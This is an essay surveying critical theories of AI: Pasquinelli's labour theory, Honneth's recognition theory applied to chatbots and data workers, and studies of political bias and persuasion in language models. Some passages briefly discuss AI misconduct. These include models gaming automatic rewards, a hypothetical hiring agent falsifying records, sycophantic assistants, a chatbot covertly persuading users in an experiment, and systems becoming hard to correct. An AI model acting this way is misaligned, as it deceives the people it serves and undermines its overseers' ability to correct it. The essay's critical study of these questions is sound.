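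In the passage that Pasquinelli relies on, Marx describes a second way to invent machines: inventors can apply the laws of mechanics and chemistry directly, without breaking down what workers do. He thought most machinery had not arisen this way, and that the method would become common only in an advanced industry that had pressed the sciences into its service, when invention "becomes a business". An AI company with thousands of researchers fits that description at least as well as it fits Babbage's.

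The media theorist Gary Hall argues instead that Pasquinelli fixes the meanings of labour and politics before he begins, whereas Hall would like AI to unsettle what people mean by both. Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3* is a mock prompt for writing Pasquinelli's book, with the instruction to "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by starting from a nineteenth-century theory.

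The 2025 lecture discusses a division among Marxists that bears on Kohlbry's point, though it doesn't mention these critics. Some Marxists explain machines by the labour form (how people divide up the work), and others by the value form (the pressure to turn everything into a measurable source of profit). Pasquinelli traces the split to Hegel, who thought the machine embodied the workers' division of labour, and to Marx, who thought it embodied capital's abstraction of value. Pasquinelli now holds that the labour theory "has to evolve into a value theory", because a tighter division of labour produces a ranking of skills, a ranking needs a measure, and the measure serves profit. This answers those who accused him of leaving capital out, but it doesn't supply the workplace evidence that Kohlbry asked for.

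It also makes the theory harder to refute. A machine may now owe its design to conflict, work, measurement or profit, and nearly all machines owe something to at least one of these. The lecture also uses the word "labour" very broadly. Pasquinelli writes that all knowledge is "a division of labour at large", by which he means any arrangement of relations, so even a map of the stars would count. The claim that AI imitates the division of labour then means little more than that AI models represent relations between things, which nobody denies. The theory can have implications for what AI can or cannot do only if "labour" means what people do at work.

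### Does its origin limit what AI can do?

Verso, the publisher of *The Eye of the Master*, calls the idea that AI may one day become autonomous "pure fantasy" on its page for the book. It argues that algorithms have always imitated social relations and the organisation of labour, and that "their purpose remains blind automation". Pasquinelli, the book's author, makes a milder claim in his lecture, that no form of automation is ever autonomous because it always depends on society and living labour.

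AI's dependence on society does not rule out the danger. A large company also depends on society for workers, roads and electricity, and it can still do things that society tries to stop. The worry about superintelligence requires only that a system act over long stretches without direction and be hard to correct when it acts badly. The system need not sustain itself or be sentient, though Verso's text conflates sentience with autonomy. Even "blind automation" offers little reassurance, since a system that pursues a target with no sense of what people wanted from it is close to the one Bostrom describes.

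The remaining argument is the one from imitation, and Levant, a sympathetic reviewer, supplies the material for an objection to it. If AI's intelligence comes from social practice, he asks, might the same be true of human intelligence? The psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought so, arguing that children learn to think by adopting patterns of activity that their community has developed over generations. If he was right, an origin in social labour doesn't rule out autonomy, since people still have ideas that nobody taught them and defy the communities that formed them.

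A system that imitates people can also surpass them. De Prony's workforce produced tables that he could not have finished in a lifetime, and Marx's collective worker has more skills than any of its members. A machine that embodied the general intellect would know more than any human being, because it drew on so many of them. The labour theory, taken literally, is a reason to expect machines that outdo every individual at many things.

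Developers no longer train models by imitation alone. For tasks with answers that a computer can check, they have the model produce many attempts, check each one, and adjust the weights so that whatever led to the successful attempts becomes more likely. If the model solves a hard problem in 2 attempts out of 100, those two get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. After enough rounds, the model may solve such problems most of the time, without anyone showing it a worker's solution during this training. Text prediction penalises a model for departing from what people wrote, but here a method that nobody has used gets the full reward if it works. DeepMind showed in 2017 how far this can go in a narrow field, when its program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol,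 one of the best human players.

Language models depend more on human work than AlphaGo Zero did. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model with random weights would never produce a working program by chance. Training on human text gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds. People also choose the problems and write the programs that check the answers. The labour theory therefore describes where the process starts and who sets its standards, but it doesn't imply a limit on how capable the resulting model can become.

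Mathematics offers the clearest test, because an unproved conjecture has no existing proof to imitate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code ever written by people, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a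 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

According to MoveTheNeedle.news, in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, first in an easier setting and then in one that seemed to offer a way of combining two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Because a person chose the problem and guided the work, the proof is weak evidence of autonomy, but it is strong evidence against the idea that such systems can only reproduce what workers already do. It is also unlike any proof that mathematicians have produced by dividing the labour among themselves. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000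 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

A defender of the theory could reply that Claude learned its mathematics from human texts and wrote the proof in a language that people had designed. Both points are true, but they also apply to Riemann, so they don't distinguish Claude's work from a human mathematician's.

Metric theories fit these developments better than the other three kinds of theory in Pasquinelli's lecture. In these theories, a way of measuring work comes first and a machine then develops from it. An automatic reward is such a measure, and training on it shapes the model towards whatever scores highly, including tricks that the measure's designers overlooked. Pasquinelli uses metric theories to explain how managers discipline workers, but he doesn't consider that a machine trained on a score might also behave in ways the managers didn't intend.

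### Who profits

The theory holds up well as a history of Babbage and the first computing machines, and in part of the perceptron. It also describes well what went into language models. Companies built them from text that huge numbers of people had written for other purposes, mostly without paying them or getting their consent, and refined them with the help of badly paid workers who label data. The companies now charge everyone else for access. Pasquinelli calls this a knowledge rent, meaning an income from controlling something others need, and he expects it to favour monopoly because few firms can afford the data centres. Thompson's complaint of 1824 fits this case well, because the people whose knowledge went into the models do not own them and sometimes have to compete with them for jobs.

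Lucas, who agrees with much of this, thinks critics on the left have been too quick to belittle the technology. He says that pointing to the labour behind it "falls somewhat flat" when the machine does what recently seemed impossible. He thinks we should dread it, because a handful of people control it. Like those critics, he dismisses apocalyptic scenarios about artificial general intelligence, which he calls a distraction from a disaster that has already begun. But concentrated ownership is dangerous even if the machines only imitate, and it is more dangerous if they can do more than that.

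Pasquinelli wants people to change the property rights and the wage system behind AI before they design alternatives to it, and he looks to the cooperative movements of past centuries as a model. Levant sees the appeal of the labour theory, since workers who made the machine's intelligence have a claim to take it back. That claim is strongest for a model that has only learned to predict human text. As developers get more of a model's ability from automatic checking and computing power, a smaller share of it comes from workers' contributions. The case for public control would then have to rest more on what the machine's owners can do to everyone else than on who made it.

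## Can an algorithm or a chatbot recognise anyone?

Few people who use AI know that workers label its training data. Pasquinelli's theory explains how companies profit from these workers, but not how going unnoticed affects a person, which is the subject of Axel Honneth's theory of recognition. Philosophers have recently applied Honneth's theory to face scanners, data work and companion chatbots, although he meant it to describe recognition between people.

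### Love, rights and esteem

Honneth started from the young Hegel and the American social psychologist George Herbert Mead, who both thought that people learn to relate to themselves by seeing themselves through others' eyes. In *Patterns of Intersubjective Recognition*, Honneth (1995) distinguishes three forms of recognition, each supporting a different "practical relation-to-self". The *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition* describes this relation as a process in which people come to experience themselves as having a certain status, not purely a belief about oneself or an emotional state.

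| Form | What others recognise | What it supports | Forms of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Needs and emotions | Basic self-confidence | Physical abuse, rape |
| Rights | The capacity for moral judgement | Self-respect | Exclusion, denial of rights |
| Esteem | Particular traits and abilities | Self-esteem | Insult, denigration |

Honneth uses "love" to mean any close bond, including friendship. His model comes from the paediatrician and psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott. A newborn does not distinguish itself from its mother and feels that it controls her. When she starts leaving it alone for longer, it hits, bites and kicks her. Winnicott thought the child was testing whether she was outside its control. If she endures this without retaliating, the child learns that she is a separate person who cares for it anyway. It can then be alone without fear, but only because the care comes from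 someone independent of it.

Respect for a person's rights doesn't require liking them, and unlike esteem it has no degrees. Honneth borrows an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who imagined a society, Nowheresville, where people are unusually kind but nobody has rights. Its members may be as well off as people elsewhere, but they can't claim good treatment as a right, so Feinberg thought they would lack the self-respect of people who can make demands of others.

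A society esteems people for what distinguishes them, measured by what that society values. Groups disagree about whose work is valuable, so Honneth expects permanent conflict over esteem. He treats disputes about income as part of that conflict.

The theory's political claim is that being denied recognition gives people a motive to fight back, and that those who share the experience may form a movement. Honneth reads the history of rights this way. He follows the sociologist T. H. Marshall, who dated civil rights to the eighteenth century, political rights to the nineteenth and social rights to the twentieth. In Honneth's view, excluded groups forced each extension of rights by appealing to a principle of equality already in the law. His evidence that rights support self-respect is weaker. He concedes that self-respect becomes visible mainly when people suffer from lacking it, and he relies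 on what American civil rights activists wrote about the shame of living without rights.

### Faces, voices and stereotypes

Waelen (2022), in *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology*, lists three ways facial recognition fails people. It can mistake one person for another, which has led police to arrest innocent people. It can put someone in the wrong category, as when software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Or its categories may not fit how people see themselves, as when a program with only the labels "male" and "female" classifies a non-binary person. These errors fall mostly on women, darker-skinned people and people outside the standard labels. Waelen thinks people in these groups learn from the errors that they count for less, and that their self-respect and self-esteem may suffer.

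This argument confuses two meanings of "recognise". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* notes that many authors distinguish identifying something from recognising it, which requires evaluating it positively. A police camera that correctly picks a protester out of a crowd identifies her without recognising her in this sense, and she might well prefer to be misidentified. Misidentification is therefore not misrecognition in itself. The disrespect lies in people's decision to sell or use a system that works badly for some of those it affects.

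Waelen and Wieczorek (2022), in *The Struggle for AI's Recognition*, make a version of this argument about gender. They cite a 2018 test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The error rate was up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. A company that releases such a product makes women look like less important customers, whether or not it meant to. They also discuss systems that repeat stereotypes, such as voice assistants with female names and servile manners, and products whose designers forgot about women. For a long time Apple's health software could not track menstruation, and some fitness apps assume that users carry their phones in a pocket.

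They sort these cases under Honneth's three headings, but the headings fit some cases better than others. A hiring program that penalises time spent raising children is plainly a case of withheld esteem. They place a missing menstruation tracker partly under love, because leaving it out ignores women's needs. But Honneth says that love cannot extend at will beyond a small circle, and nobody expects love from a phone maker.

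Waelen and Wieczorek admit that it is "a strong claim" that such failures damage women's self-confidence, and they ask for studies to test it. Their evidence is about social comparison on Instagram and fitness-tracker users who miss their targets, so the harm to self-worth from biased AI remains a plausible hypothesis.

Waelen says that software can misrecognise people in the same ways as a human being can, though without intending to, because people may experience their relation to it as similar to a social one. Waelen and Wieczorek rely more on the idea that AI systems carry and amplify misrecognition that already exists in society. This idea has a precedent in recognition theory, where most theorists agree that a constitution can disrespect people because it expresses the attitudes of those who wrote it and those who keep it in force. Biased software can express attitudes in the same way,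 but only to the extent that its behaviour reflects what some people think or tolerate.

### The people in the basement

Horkheimer compared capitalist society to a skyscraper. The capitalists live at the top, the poor live at the bottom, and the basement is a slaughterhouse, but the upper windows have a beautiful view of the stars. Waelen and Deranty (2026) apply this picture to the AI industry in "Making AI work: A critical theory of AI production" (*Constellations*). They follow the human labour in AI from extracting raw materials, through labelling data and moderating content, to developing models. Much of this work is insecure and hidden from the public, and the workers often don't know who they are working for or what their work contributes to.

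Waelen and Deranty accept that a theory of these harms could start from exploitation, but they prefer recognition because the harms come from social, cultural and geopolitical hierarchies as well as economic ones. On their account, the industry misrecognises people both as workers and as inhabitants of the "majority world", the poorer countries where most of humanity lives.

The choice makes particular sense for the hidden work. An engineer and a data labeller may both have contributed to the same model, but nobody can esteem a contribution they have never heard of. The concept of recognition also carries a risk, because a company could thank its labellers on its website and go on paying them the same. Critics of recognition theory have long feared that it would push the distribution of wealth off the political agenda. Honneth would answer that pay is one of the ways a society shows esteem,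 so thanks without better pay would mean little.

Data workers have also begun to organise, as one would expect from the theory. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form a union. But their main complaints were low pay and psychological harm from the material, which a theory of exploitation explains about as well as a theory of recognition does.

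### Companion chatbots

Companies sell some chatbots as friends, partners or mentors. In *Digital loneliness*, Jacobs (2024) regards loneliness as a symptom of disturbed recognition and doubts that such chatbots can cure it. Lonely people have often found that others overlook them, reject them or don't take them seriously. A chatbot may ease this pain, but it doesn't change the user's relations with other people, so the loneliness is merely "digitized". Jacobs likens the user's situation to an echo chamber, in which people in effect talk to themselves.

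Jacobs does allow chatbots a limited use. Someone who has withdrawn from company could practise conversation with one, much as a patient wears a cast for a few weeks while a bone heals. A better model is the game Pokémon Go, which sends players outdoors to hunt for virtual creatures and has led even some long-term recluses to leave the house and spend time with others.

For *Missing the human in AI* (2026), Monti, Grünloh and Worthington each used the free version of Replika, the best-known companion chatbot, for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. They found it clumsy and often irritating. It suggested watching television together, insisted that it was real, and sent one of them a blurred "romantic" selfie that she could see only if she paid. She still kept using it for half an hour after her partner had called her to dinner, and later bought the avatar jeans because she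 felt sorry for it.

Monti and colleagues derive three kinds of dehumanisation from this. First, users open up to something that cannot reciprocate, which Monti and colleagues see as an injury to the users' dignity. Second, users may gradually lower their idea of friendship to fit what a chatbot offers and treat other people accordingly. Third, institutions may replace human carers with chatbots. The argument draws on Habermas and the ethics of care, not on Honneth, but it relies on the same demand for reciprocity. The journals are weak evidence because three academics with a professional interest in the harms of a 2023 chatbot are unlike its lonely customers. Many of the blunders they recorded would also be rarer in a current model, though the claim that reciprocity is impossible doesn't depend on the blunders.

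By contrast, Jacobs's claim that companions sustain loneliness can be tested experimentally. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues tested it in their 2025 article *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, the companion continued to reduce loneliness over a week. The best explanation they found was that users felt heard.

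A longer study gives more reason for concern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Since participants chose how much to use it, the correlation doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely.

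Chatbots therefore give short-term relief, but Jacobs may still be right about the long term. The finding that users felt heard is harder for the theory to accommodate. If people's relation to themselves depends on feeling recognised, a good enough imitation of recognition might be enough, and a follower of Honneth has to explain why it matters that nobody is actually recognising the user.

### The user's own dignity

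One explanation is that people wrong themselves when they accept the imitation. van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, base this on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of second-personal respect, the respect that people show in making claims on one another. Their argument has five premises:

1. Dignity is the standing of a full member of the moral community, who may make claims on the others and must answer theirs.
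2. People acknowledge this standing in how they address one another. If a stranger is treading on your foot, you needn't appeal to his sympathy or the good of the world. You can demand that he move, and in doing so you treat him as someone able to understand a demand and act on it.
3. This respect has to run both ways. Anyone who grants such authority to something that cannot return the respect submits to it.
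4. Current chatbots cannot return it, because they lack moral attitudes and cannot respond to moral reasons.
5. People who bring a chatbot their complaints, take its advice or seek its friendship treat it as if it could.

These users therefore fail to respect themselves. The paper's example is Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula, according to legend, wanted to make consul. Senators who had to treat the horse's opinions as a colleague's would have debased themselves, however politely it behaved.

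van der Rijt and colleagues don't object to every use. Asking for the weather forecast is harmless, like using a cash machine. Asking for a weekly schedule that doesn't neglect one's friends is already risky, because deciding what counts as neglect takes moral judgement. Complaining to a helpdesk chatbot is worse, since a complaint also seeks a sincere acknowledgement of the wrong. Companions are the worst case. The authors accept that companions may help some lonely people but treat this as a separate question, because giving up one's dignity for some benefit is a typical failure of self-respect. No measurement of loneliness could therefore refute them.

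The fifth premise is doubtful. A person can take a chatbot's suggestion as they would take one from a self-help book, without granting it any authority over them. The paper's reply is that chatbots are designed to invite users to grant them authority, and that even sceptical users sometimes do. That is a good reason to change the design, but it doesn't show that most users submit to chatbots. Current models often change course when a user gives them a moral reason, so the fourth premise has to rest on the claim that the change isn't sincere.

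The story of Incitatus also suggests a simpler explanation, since it was Caligula who humiliated the senators and not his horse. When a railway company makes an angry passenger complain to a chatbot, the company has decided that the complaint isn't worth a person's time. Honneth's theory covers that insult well, without our having to decide whether the passenger has failed in self-respect.

### An assistant that always agrees

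Honneth's theory has difficulty with esteem that helps to keep people in subordinate positions, such as a slave owner's praise for a slave's loyalty or a preacher's praise for the devoted housewife. Rutherford reports in *Honneth's dialectical shortcoming* that critics think Honneth pays too little attention to recognition as a tool of domination.

In response to this objection, Honneth concedes that such praise may raise people's self-esteem, and that people at the time find it hard to tell from legitimate praise unless the recipients rebel. His test is to compare the promise implied in the praise with the material changes that follow. If an employer starts calling its staff entrepreneurs but gives them no more say or security than before, the recognition is ideological.

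Suppose a warehouse worker tells a chatbot every evening about her impossible quotas, and it replies that she is handling the pressure brilliantly. She sleeps better, but her quotas stay the same. The praise fails Honneth's test because it doesn't change her working conditions.

Unlike the slave owner, who praises a particular role, an assistant whose training favoured answers that people like tends to approve of whatever the user already thinks. If the worker decided to organise a strike, it might call that brilliant too, so it can encourage rebellion as easily as conformity. Monti and colleagues found Replika uneven in this respect. It told one of them that blanket government surveillance was comforting, "like having a big, extended family watching over us". When another posed as a toxic employee slandering a co-worker on sick leave, it took the co-worker's side.

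Winnicott's account of love better explains what is wrong with constant agreement. An infant learns from its mother's resistance that it lives among other people. A user who meets no resistance does not learn this, and learns nothing about themselves from approval that was certain in advance. Developers can make an assistant more likely to disagree, which would help its users think, but this would not make it an independent person with claims of its own, which is what Honneth requires.

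### Could people owe recognition to a machine?

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. Business Standard's report that month, *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, says the ban applies only in extreme cases. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called the protection of model welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's December 2026 article *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*. He fears that models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

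Theorists of recognition disagree about what can receive it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most hold that only those who can give recognition can properly receive it, so a recipient must be able to see others as free and equal and to accept obligations towards them. A minority defend a wider concept, on which people recognise anything whose valuable features they treat with adequate regard, including animals and inanimate nature. On the narrow view, a model that only imitates moral understanding has no claim to recognition. Even a model that could suffer might have none, although on the wide view its capacity to suffer would be enough for some regard.

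Anthropic's ban can be justified by the wide view and some chance that the models can suffer, without treating Claude as an equal. Most countries forbid cruelty to horses without treating them as equals, so even van der Rijt and colleagues could accept the ban. Another reason for it, which doesn't depend on the models' inner lives, is that people who practise cruelty on something so humanlike may get used to it.

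Suleyman's two arguments are independent. Models learn from human writing, which is full of people who resent disrespect and fight it, so a model might imitate that struggle without feeling anything. His warning about control could therefore be right whether or not models are conscious, but it isn't evidence that they lack consciousness. Telling slaves that they had rights also made them harder to control, and that never counted against their having rights. If models have no interests, the danger he describes is a good reason not to train them to believe they do. If they might have some, developers face a conflict between safety and decent treatment, and banning gratuitous cruelty by users is one of the easier precautions.

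### A system that needs nobody's approval

In Hegel's story of master and slave, the winner of a fight to the death spares the loser and makes him a slave. The victory disappoints him because he wanted recognition from someone whose judgement he respects, and he doesn't respect a slave's. Even the stronger party needs something he cannot get by force. Honneth's hopes for progress rely on a similar need, since excluded groups can win through protest, shaming and appeals to equality when their opponents care how others see them.

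Unlike a master who secretly wants his subjects' respect, a capable AI system pursuing its own goal need not care about recognition. If it didn't, a struggle for recognition would not influence it. Protest could still influence the company that runs the system, for as long as the company could stop the system.

Such a system could also harm people without misrecognising them. When software treats women as second-rate customers, it reflects what its makers thought or failed to think about. But if a hiring agent falsifies personnel records against everyone's wishes, the harm doesn't express anyone's contempt. Honneth's theory can still be used to condemn the employer for deploying the agent without asking the people affected. That is a serious charge, but it doesn't explain why the agent behaved as it did.

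The theory is more useful on what people would lose even if such systems followed instructions. Honneth ties esteem to what a person contributes, so if machines outperformed people at nearly all valued work, this would threaten people's self-esteem even if nobody lost income. But rights don't depend on being useful, so the theory gives people grounds to insist on their political standing after their labour has lost its value, though not the power to defend it.

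His theory also shows why the feeling of being recognised would be a bad target for training. A powerful system rewarded for producing this feeling could praise its users more and more convincingly and steer them away from anyone likely to disagree with them. Bostrom's machine that turns its sponsor into a grinning idiot would score perfectly on this target, because the sponsor would feel entirely recognised, even though the machine had never been free to think badly of him.

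## In what sense are language models ideological?

Critical theorists often say that chatbots give their users an ideological picture of the world, and they can mean three different things by this. Suppose a woman loses her warehouse job to a robot and asks a chatbot why. First, the chatbot might recommend one party's policies. Second, it might offer no opinion but tell her that the job market is changing and she should invest in her skills, because that is how people usually talk about losing a job. Third, she might take the reply as the judgment of a mind outside society and forget the writers, data workers and company that produced it.

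People often run these claims together, although each could be true without the others and each needs its own evidence.

### Political opinions

Researchers usually measure a model's politics with questionnaires. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three of them to six leading models, and all six leaned left. On 500 questions that divide American voters, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the researchers added a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the figure rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

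Törnberg and Schimmel think the models already assume an anonymous asker is on the left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favourite 75 percent of the time. When asked who was probably asking the questions, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. The result is also lopsided because a score of 75 percent has more room to fall than to rise. Under either explanation, a respondent with settled convictions would not change sides because of one sentence.

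Wording alone can have a similar effect. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The swap reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for seven models with downloadable weights, and in 4.2 percent for three closed models. On multiple-choice questions, the closed model GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, but the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did so in less than 1 percent, so this weakness is not inherent to language models.

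Models from different companies also disagree. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a test by the research studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and forbade them to hedge. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and so did not show what people see in ChatGPT. The ban on hedging also exaggerates the contrast, because a model that leans only slightly towards one party still has to pick a candidate.

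The models look less extreme in more ordinary writing tasks. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), researchers had six models write about 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Five mostly ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while the sixth, Grok, deviated on migration, crime and gender.

OpenAI wrote in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that it wants ChatGPT to have no political bias "in any direction". It estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's live responses showed any sign of bias, according to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, but that is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users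 overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

Language models express political opinions, but these vary with the company that made the model, the wording of the question and the person asking, and developers can reduce them. Many critical theorists would consider a perfectly neutral model no less ideological, because the middle of a country's politics, such as Sweden's, is also a political position, though people who hold it rarely have to defend it.

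### The most ordinary way of speaking

The best-known version of this idea comes from Leif Weatherby, a professor of German who directs the Digital Theory Lab at New York University. His essay for Jacobin, *ChatGPT Is an Ideology Machine* (2023), begins with a shooting at Michigan State University, after which a diversity office at Vanderbilt University issued a statement about community and "caring for one another". A footnote credited ChatGPT with the first draft, and the office apologised after an outcry. Weatherby calls the statement boilerplate and finds only the footnote remarkable. ChatGPT had produced what an institution says on such occasions, and without the footnote the statement would have passed as the institution's own.

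The essay claims that such systems bring ideology to the surface "quantitatively". The penalty used in training, −ln *p*, shows how that could work. Suppose that when people write "after losing her job, she had to improve her", they continue with "skills" eight times in ten and with something else, such as "bargaining position", the other two. A model that gives "skills" a probability of 0.8 receives an average penalty of 0.50. The penalty rises to 0.69 if the probability is 0.5 and to 0.64 if it is 0.95, so the model does best by matching people's habits exactly. It therefore learns how often people write as if unemployment were a personal failing, without anyone having to teach it that view.

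In the book that followed, *Language Machines* (2025), Weatherby bases this on structuralism, the theory of language that grew out of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's work. Saussure held that a word gets its value from its relations to other words. French *mouton* covers both the animal and the meat, so its value differs from that of English "sheep", since English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. A model trained on text has only such relations to learn from, yet it writes fluently. Weatherby takes this as evidence that the structuralists were right about language. He doesn't conclude that the model thinks, and he writes that language "is not thought or meaning as such" (quoted in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, Kirschenbaum 2025).

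This puts Weatherby at odds with many other critics of AI. In an interview with Robin Manley, he accuses them of "remainder humanism", the habit of conceding that machines can do something and then insisting that people do it better or more truly. He says the linguist Emily Bender retreats to the claim that the essence of language is the speaker's intention, and Noam Chomsky to the claim that language is really cognition and not words. Weatherby thinks such arguments turn criticism into a contest between people and machines, in which each new model leaves critics less to claim as uniquely human and nobody examines what the machines produce.

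This is a sound warning about method, because a critic who defines writing by what machines can't yet do will have to change the definition as machines improve. It is less fair to Chomsky, who by Weatherby's own account has held the same view since 1957 and so hasn't retreated. Weatherby also counts people who worry about superintelligence as remainder humanists because, he says, they accept the machine's supremacy and ask what to do with what is left to humans. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a sharp distinction between humans and machines. He puts gorillas, people and computers on one scale of ability and asks what happens to whoever is no longer at the top. Weatherby tells Manley that superintelligence "is not occurring", but offers no argument about what the systems can do.

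The measurements of political opinion complicate his theory. "Illegal immigrants" is ordinary language to some Americans and offensive to others, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that models tend to follow the user's vocabulary. A society has several common senses, and a model can continue any of them. The opposite votes of Grok and GPT suggest that the default depends partly on the company's later training, though the two models had also searched different websites.

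Not every commonplace is ideological in what Geuss called its function, either. A condolence message, for example, doesn't seem to keep anyone in power. Advice to improve one's skills is more plausibly ideological in this sense, because it directs attention away from the employer, but it can only have that function if it affects what people think.

### Can a chatbot change minds unnoticed?

Chatbots can change people's minds through open argument. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rate it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. Most of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let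 them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have said instead. Even after this training, the AI moved opinion 4.1 points further.

The gap between the AI and the debaters closed only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Without this limit, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones.

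In another of the experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and AI raised 21.3 pence more. But among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Ideology is supposed to work through messages that nobody recognises as persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came close to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, gave American voters four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used the ordinary chatbot, while another used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject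 came up naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period, then had a single conversation in which it openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a ballot measure for $1,500 a month, those effects would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Weekly surveys gave no sign that the covert effect was growing over time. Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

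This counts against the idea that a company could quietly steer a population by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. It does not show that secrecy weakens persuasion, because the two treatments differed in many other ways. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument. Those who did saw a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Velez and colleagues also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or weighed its pros and cons. The praise moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. Slanted answers seem to persuade people reasonably well once they are discussing the subject.

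The experiment provides even less evidence about the ordinary language that interests Weatherby. Both chatbots ran on the same models and had the same verbal habits. If those habits influenced users, they influenced every group alike, so comparing the groups could not reveal the effect. The researchers also gave the chatbot hidden instructions to contradict people, whereas ideology mostly confirms what people already take for granted. And they asked for opinions on one policy, not which explanations of poverty or unemployment came to mind.

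A better test would give people models with different default vocabularies for a year, then ask them to explain in their own words why workers lose their jobs. Until somebody runs such a test, the influence of a model's ordinary language is a hypothesis. A critic can't cite people's failure to notice the influence as evidence for it.

### Reification

The warehouse worker who takes a chatbot for an alien mind is making a different mistake, which Marxists call reification. The Hungarian philosopher György Lukács developed the idea in 1923 from Marx's account of commodities. In a market, what people owe and do for one another appears as a fact about things, such as a price, and acquires what Lukács called a "phantom objectivity". Hudis's *Digital Reification and the Future of Critical Thought* (2026) extends the concept to the mechanical handling of thought. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness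 of the Tech Bro* presents language models as a straightforward example, because the work of countless people appears to us as an autonomous agent whose course we have to accept.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi reach a similar view without Marx in *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and compare these models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which also connect people who never meet.

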